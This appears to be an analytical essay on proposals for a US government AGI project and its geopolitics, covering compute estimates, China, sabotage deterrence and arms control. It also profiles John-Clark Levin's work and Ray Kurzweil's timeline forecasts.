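Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls it The Project and presents it mainly as a forecast. In his scenario, scientists, executives and officials gradually come to agree that AGI is close. A frightening demonstration, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated American laboratories, might then bring in the national security agencies. Aschenbrenner expects the government to work with the laboratories much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without needing to nationalize them. The leading laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

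Aschenbrenner thinks companies cannot stop China from stealing their models, and that no chief executive should command something as militarily powerful as superintelligence. A single project with a clear lead could also use some of that lead to work on safety, while competing companies might not dare to. He would add an alliance of democracies and an offer to share the peaceful benefits with other states that gave up their own superintelligence projects. The offer would give a rival more reason to hold back, but the rival would have to trust an American promise not to use superintelligence against it.

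*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a forum post, accepts that AI will become essential to military competition but denies that a state takeover follows, citing industries such as electricity, aerospace and the internet. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy replied that those industries had no choke point comparable to uranium enrichment, while AGI may have one in its enormous training clusters. That is a good reason to think a state could take control, but a weaker reason to think it would want to, especially while private companies are building the clusters at their own expense.

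The other call came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission also wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves orders to the front of a supplier's queue. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

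Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. The commission also defined AGI both as matching humans in every cognitive domain and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, conflating AGI with superintelligence. It called for what Levin and Maas term a sprint, but did not identify what they term a runway.

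Michael Kuiken, one of two commissioners who explained their reasoning to Axios (2025), had told colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. This is very close to the preemptive reasoning that Levin and Maas predicted. Asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said most people would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. His reply addresses who should win but not the outcome in which both sides get −20.

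A year later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) did not publicly repeat the call for an AGI program among its technology proposals. Those proposals include a "Quantum First" goal by 2030 and rules under which Chinese customers could rent the most advanced chips through the cloud but not buy them. One recommendation, on competition in advanced technology, is classified, so the commission may have dropped the AGI program or moved it there.

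### What a national project could buy

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate for Epoch AI how much computing power the United States could put into one model. They assume the government pools private chips and the project receives about $244 billion a year. That is 0.8% of GDP, the share that all of NASA received at the height of Apollo, and twice Levin and Maas's benchmark.

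Berg and Ho made the estimate in two ways. They first started from Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 22 billion operations a second for each dollar of its price. They assumed three years of spending, with 80% going to hardware, and chips that improve by 30% a year. Running that hardware for 100 days at 40% of its capacity, and doubling the result to account for less precise arithmetic, gives about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. They then extrapolated Nvidia's American sales and got the equivalent of 27 million H100s, or about 3 × 10^29 operations. Their headline figure is 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4.

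Electricity would probably not prevent this. The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, but companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027.

Berg and Ho conclude that a national project could bring such a training run forward by about two years. Roughly one of those years would come from consolidation alone, because pooling existing chips would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. Consolidation now looks like the more important part, because the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan for 2026 is more than three times the annual budget in the estimate. A government's main advantage would therefore be its power to make competitors combine their chips.

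The estimate is not a forecast that such a project will happen. Berg and Ho warn that developers have to do some test runs one after another before a very large run, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Nobody knows whether 2 × 10^29 operations would be enough for AGI.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump ordered a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) directs the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data with the supercomputers at its national laboratories, in order to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the system working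 on one of them. The Department of Energy (2025) says the goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

For now, the Genesis Mission is a program to apply AI to science, not to build AGI, which the order never mentions. The order provides no new money, so the work depends on what Congress appropriates. Some of its procedures could be useful to a later sprint project, including security vetting for outside researchers and standard agreements for sharing data and models with companies. But the comparison with the Manhattan Project is not a sign of a runway.

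### What is known about China

The case for an American sprint would be much stronger if China had begun one. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, is state-backed, but there is no public evidence that its budget approaches that of a sprint project.

State support for Chinese AI companies is easier to document. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that China distributes open-weight models, which anyone can download, to make other countries dependent on them, and that the state supports this strategy with policy and capital. It also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. One annex of its report concerns the developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.

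This is an ambitious industrial policy, but giving models away is nearly the opposite of a secret rush to build AGI. Copying American models also helps China catch up more than it helps China get ahead. China could still be hiding a separate program, but without public evidence of one, the argument for an American project rests largely on Kuiken's assumption that China may be further along than it appears.

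### Sabotage and escalation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would try to disable the project, first by spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by physically attacking data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argued that a Manhattan Project for AGI would be provocative and hard to hide, and could lead to the conflict it was supposed to help win.

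If successful sabotage cuts a lone sprinter's payoff in the first table from 5 to 0, sprinting stops being worthwhile once the chance of such sabotage exceeds 40%. The threshold would be lower if sabotage might lead to war.

Aschenbrenner treats the danger of sabotage as a reason for a government project, because only the state could defend data centers against a determined foreign power. But a rival that saw those defenses being built would have a reason to attack before they were finished, so his solution could make the project's early years especially dangerous.

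Deterrence through sabotage requires a state to know when its rival is getting close. It can see large data centers but not better training methods. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) contends that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If so, Beijing could judge American progress fairly well, but Washington may not know as much about China's. A state working from poor information might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

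### Is AGI the right target?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), question whether reaching AGI would be a decisive event. Like Martin and Halina, they point out that AGI has no equivalent of the first nuclear test. They add that most of its economic and military effects would come only after organizations learned to use it. If they are right, being first by a few months would not bring lasting dominance, and the game would not be one-off. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers a related question, whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself.

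However, some capabilities matter as soon as someone has them. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, point to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which by April 2026 had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. An attacker with that list could use it without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. But Mythos Preview also shows that a government can have urgent reasons to intervene well before AGI, so AGI may be the wrong goal for a government program.

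### Whether arms control could work

In June 2026, Niall Ferguson, at whose firm Levin has an advisory role, called for an arms control agreement that covers AI and an American-Chinese regime to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading. He compares America's lead in AI to its atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and fears that China will act before the lead becomes decisive. He thinks China might take control of the Taiwan Strait, perhaps starting with a claim to collect customs duties, in order to gain TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Soviet leaders would not discuss limits on nuclear weapons until they had caught up, but he thinks China should want to talk now because it is behind and vulnerable.

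Dodge and Hochberg also think China wants a treaty because it is behind, but they expect it to cheat while the United States complies. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They argue that verification would be almost impossible because the same model can write both legal briefs and phishing campaigns, and because inspectors cannot count computing time or talent as they count missiles. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They want the United States to deny China chips and other inputs without seeking China's agreement.

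The verification argument is strong against a treaty that limits what states do with a model, but weaker against one that limits the largest training runs. The cluster Berg and Ho describe would use more electricity than New York City, and Dodge and Hochberg call hardware the most visible input. Their own policy also requires governments to know where chips go, and they admit that some chips evade controls. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men who had allegedly concealed where servers were really going. Better chip tracking would therefore help with both export controls and a treaty.

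Ferguson does not explain how either side would check the other. Without a way to check, it is hard to see how Washington or Beijing would become confident enough to hold back.

### Secrecy and cooperation in 2026

Levin and Maas suggested two signs that a government believed in a runway: an abrupt turn toward nationalism in its AI policy, or opaque funding for new partnerships with private companies. The first sign has partly appeared. The Trump administration's stated aim is "global AI dominance", and in January 2026 the Pentagon announced a plan for an "AI-first" fighting force. But the administration has directed companies very little. By Ferguson's account, it told Congress not to create a new AI regulator, and an order signed on 2 June only asks some developers to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

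A clearer move toward secrecy came in early December. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. On 5 December the companies announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government first, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

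This resembles the silence around fission research before the Manhattan Project, but a government starting a sprint would want more work done, and the agency reportedly asked for less. The request also covered only one field, where a leak could do immediate damage. The request is good evidence that officials will try to control a dangerous private discovery, but only weak evidence that they think a state project could achieve AGI.

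Britain, meanwhile, was moving toward cooperation. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He plans to pursue it through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. On Levin and Maas's account, a leader who thinks the tipping point is near would be tempted to race. But Britain gives up little by calling for restraint, because it has little chance of beating the United States or China.

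Those two countries' actions are more informative. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalls that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Wire China mentions a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, and the Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* notes that Xi has called for measures to prevent AI risks. None of this limits what either country may build, but it does not look like a collapse of cooperation.

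Kuiken's reasoning, the language of dominance and the agency's request all fit the prediction of a shift, but there is less evidence that the shift was sudden. The commission called for a race in 2024, before anyone had a roadmap, and there is no public sign that Congress has funded the effort. Levin and Maas expected an abrupt change if the runway depended on a few theoretical breakthroughs, but not if progress came smoothly from adding more inputs. Much of the progress since 2020 has come that way, so there may never have been a single moment when a government project became feasible.

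A state may also be able to race to AGI without starting a government project. American companies already spend more than a Manhattan Project would, and the US government can help them by leaving them largely unregulated and restricting China's access to chips. To the Chinese government, this could look much like a sprint, even though the US government has never formally decided to begin one.

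## Levin's work with Ray Kurzweil and later public views

Levin and Maas gave no date for AGI in their 2020 paper. Levin now works for Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029. The paper's approach looks quite different from Kurzweil's. Levin and Maas ask whether the theory is ready, while Kurzweil mostly extrapolates from the falling price of computing.

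### From private navies to AI

Levin published his first book, *Private Anti-Piracy Navies*, in 2013 with John J. Pitney Jr., a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College. *Private maritime security* (Kirt, 2015) reports a lecture that Levin gave about the book at UCLA. Somali pirates had begun holding whole ships and crews for ransom, and national navies could not protect all the shipping, so companies bought surplus boats, converted them and sent them to the Horn of Africa. Levin thought the US Navy could deal with the pirates, but only by neglecting more important work such as missile defense. He predicted that in the long run countries would shrink their fleets and hire private security in a crisis.

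So he was already interested in when companies can take over a job people expect states to do, a question he and Maas returned to in 2020.

His interest in AI may be older than the book. According to *John-Clark Levin*, his biography at Yorktown Institute, a Washington think tank where he is a fellow, he has studied AI for 16 years at Claremont, Harvard and Cambridge, which would mean he started in about 2010. An earlier biography from Singularity University, a training organization that Kurzweil co-founded, mentions only a decade of study, at Harvard and Cambridge. In March 2026 he was still completing a Cambridge PhD on foresight about AI, according to *Superintelligent AI*, an event announcement from St John's College. He is also the senior AI adviser at Greenmantle, Niall Ferguson's consulting firm, and advises Subsense, which develops brain-computer interfaces.

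### The research for Kurzweil

None of these biographies says when Levin started working with Kurzweil. He had started by the time Kurzweil wrote the acknowledgements for *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), which thank Levin for research and data analysis that Kurzweil called "a basic foundation of this book". Kurzweil thanks Levin directly after his own family, and names him again in a list of 16 people who helped with research, writing and logistics. We can't tell whether Levin took the job before the 2020 paper, or whether Kurzweil's ideas influenced the paper.

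Kurzweil does not say which data Levin analyzed. Levin cannot have come up with the book's two main dates, because Kurzweil had published one in 1999 and the other by 2005.

At Kurzweil Technologies, Levin leads what Yorktown Institute calls "foresight and metrology about timelines and roadmaps to AGI". Metrology is the science of measurement, so this is close to the kind of work he and Maas wanted researchers to do. He also studies how to keep broadly superhuman systems safe and under human control, and follows new uses of AI in biomedicine, materials science and humanoid robotics. The earlier Singularity University biography mentions the roadmap to superintelligence and the life sciences but not safety. Safety may have become a bigger part of the job since then, or it may have been left out because the biography was short.

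### Kurzweil's method and dates

Kurzweil's forecasts rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design, so computing gets exponentially cheaper. His main evidence is a graph of the most computing speed a constant dollar could buy in each year from 1939 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie roughly on a straight line, and approximate figures for electromechanical machines extend it back to the 1880s. The trend began before the transistor was invented, and Kurzweil expects new technologies to continue it once transistors cannot shrink further.

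By his figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote as it did in 2005. That is 13 to 14 doublings in roughly 18 years, which matches the rate he gives of one every 16 months.

The 2029 date is strictly a forecast that AI will pass a Turing test, in which a machine must converse by text so well that people cannot tell it from a human. Turing did not specify how to run the test, so Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor agreed on unusually demanding rules for a bet about it. Kurzweil thinks an AI that could pass would already be far better than the best humans in most fields and would have to hide this, because the judges would know it was a machine if it solved every math problem instantly.

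A system could pass the test without being AGI. A conversation of a few hours might not reveal, for example, that the system cannot learn a new job over several months. But judges who can ask about anything would expose most other gaps, so the two milestones should be fairly close together.

Kurzweil expects the Singularity around 2045. He uses the term to mean that people will have merged with AI and expanded their intelligence so much that we cannot now comprehend the result. He predicts that during the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the brain's cortex to computers in the cloud. The artificial part of a person's mind would have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, rising to many millions of times by 2045.

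Going from thousands to millions takes about ten doublings, or 13 years and four months at 16 months each. If the increase came only from cheaper computing, people would need the connection by about the end of 2031 to meet the 2045 forecast. Higher spending or better software could make up for a later start. But the forecast also depends on technology for safely connecting a brain to chips, which cheaper chips alone will not produce and which may not improve at the same rate.

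Critics in 2005 called Kurzweil's timeline too optimistic or the Singularity impossible. He kept both dates in his 2024 book, and after the advances of the past two years, 2029 looks much less extravagant than it once did. Whether he still held to them in late 2026 is less clear. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), published in November, he described AI as a way for humans to expand who they are and said the expansion would be exponential, without giving dates. Nothing in those remarks suggests that he had changed his mind, but the 2024 book is better evidence for what he predicts.

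### What a 12-to-16-month doubling time implies

In a footnote to a paper on AI and global security, Ferguson credits Levin with a modern counterpart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In this version, the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 12 to 16 months. The 16-month figure matches Kurzweil's rate, but Ferguson doesn't explain where the 12-month figure comes from.

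If computing per dollar doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(120/d) over ten years. The table compares Levin's range with two slower rates: a two-year doubling and the 30% annual improvement in chips that Berg and Ho assumed.

| Doubling time | Yearly improvement | Factor after 10 years | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | about 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 16 months | 68% | about 180 | 4.4 |
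| 24 months | 41% | 32 | 6.6 |
| about 32 months | 30% | 14 | 8.8 |

A four-month difference in doubling time changes the ten-year result more than fivefold. Computing that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years at the fastest rate, $5.5 million at the slower end of Levin's range, and more than $70 million at Berg and Ho's rate.

Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Kurzweil plots the best machine of each year and adjusts for inflation, while Berg and Ho start from one Nvidia chip and account separately for gains from less precise arithmetic. But that probably doesn't explain all of a gap this large. Anyone using the 12-to-16-month figure in a forecast would first need to know which kind of computation it describes.

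The choice also affects how much time a sprint project could save. If the government spent all the money on computing without driving up the price, a budget ten times that of existing projects would buy immediately what an unchanged budget could buy 3.3 to 4.4 years later, on Levin's range. A hundredfold budget would gain 6.6 to 8.9 years. At Berg and Ho's rate, the gains would be almost 9 and 18 years. Spending heavily now therefore saves less time if computing gets cheaper faster, although even three years could be decisive in a race.

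### A smooth trend and a threshold

Computing can get cheaper at a steady rate while the theory of AGI advances in jumps. DARPA's program in the 1980s got its fast computers but not the methods to use them. AGI needs both, so it arrives only when the later of the two does. If developers could afford the necessary hardware in 2029 but nobody found the last important idea until 2034, AGI would come in 2034. Over those five years, computing per dollar would have grown by a factor of 13 to 32 on Levin's range, so the first AGI would have far more hardware than it needed, and its owners could run many copies. A late discovery would make the transition more abrupt, much as in Levin and Maas's scenario without a runway.

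To get a date from the price of computing, a forecaster also has to estimate how much computing AGI requires, and nobody knows that number well. A strength of Kurzweil's method is that exponential growth limits how far an error in this estimate moves the date. If the estimate is ten times too low, the forecast is off by only 3.3 to 4.4 years, and a thousandfold error moves it by 10 to 13 years. This helps to explain how someone in 1999 could make a reasonable forecast for 2029 without knowing which kind of software would work.

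The trend gives no such protection if a necessary idea is missing. Kurzweil's long record of one hardware technology replacing another shows that machines compute faster, but we can infer little from it about how soon people will work out what those machines should compute. The best reply on Kurzweil's behalf is that cheap computing lets researchers run more experiments and try methods that were once too expensive, so it should help them find the missing ideas sooner. This seems right, and it is a reason to expect the threshold to come earlier than it would have with expensive hardware, but we can't use it to predict when.

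Kurzweil doesn't rely on hardware alone. He attributes AI's recent breakthroughs to better algorithms and large amounts of data. In 2024 he wrote that the key precursors of the Singularity were moving from theoretical science into active research and development. This resembles the idea of a runway, but he was describing progress in general, not proposing a test for when a state should act.

The conflict is mainly over how confident anyone can be about a date. Levin and Maas's view that some basic ideas were probably still missing in 2020 is consistent with AGI in 2029 only if those ideas arrived fairly soon afterward. To finish by the end of 2029, a 3.5-year sprint would have had to begin by mid-2026, and an eight-year sprint by the end of 2021. No government is known to have started one in that time. If Kurzweil's date is right, private companies will most likely reach AGI first, without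 the kind of state project the paper was about.

If the scaling hypothesis is correct, the tension mostly disappears, because computing and data would largely determine the date. Levin and Maas doubted the hypothesis in 2020, and taking a job with Kurzweil doesn't show that Levin has changed his mind.

### Levin's own statements since 2020

Levin's views on that question are hard to document. His biographies mention commentary in the Wall Street Journal, TIME and MIT Technology Review, but give no titles or dates. None of his known publications since 2020 revisits the six signals or gives a year in which he expects AGI.

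The best indication of Levin's recent concerns is St John's College's announcement of a public conversation, "Superintelligent AI: Catastrophic Risk and Existential Hope", scheduled for 25 March 2026. The college named two dangers, that bad actors would misuse superintelligence and that it would escape human control altogether. It also promised a discussion of the benefits, such as breakthroughs in medicine and materials science, and some predictions about the path forward. The announcement is good evidence of what Levin thought worth discussing, but it contains no probabilities or dates and doesn't record what he told the audience.

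His biography at the Free Press, an American news site, also gives his subject as foresight about superintelligent AI and what it would mean for humanity (The Free Press, *John-Clark Levin*). In *The Death of History*, an article for the same site, Ferguson and Levin (2026) address a present harm, Holocaust denial, and ask whether there is any remedy now that AI and recommendation algorithms have overwhelmed the tools that used to expose it. This concern is about misuse and doesn't depend on AGI. Both men signed the article, so we can fairly attribute its general position to Levin, but we can't infer from it what he thinks about losing control of more capable systems.

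Levin's research on human control deals with a problem that Kurzweil's forecasts leave open. Kurzweil argues that people will not ultimately compete with AI, because it will become an extension of their own minds. But he expects AI to reach human level in 2029 and people to connect their brains to it only in the 2030s. Until then, people would have to control highly capable, separate systems by other means. Kurzweil acknowledges that failing to handle the dangers could threaten human survival. It is unclear whether Levin shares his hopes for merging. Both advise Subsense, but that is little evidence of what Levin expects brain-computer interfaces to achieve.

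The 2020 paper is still the clearest statement under Levin's name on competition between the United States and China. Ferguson argues for arms control, but he credits Levin only with the point about computing prices.
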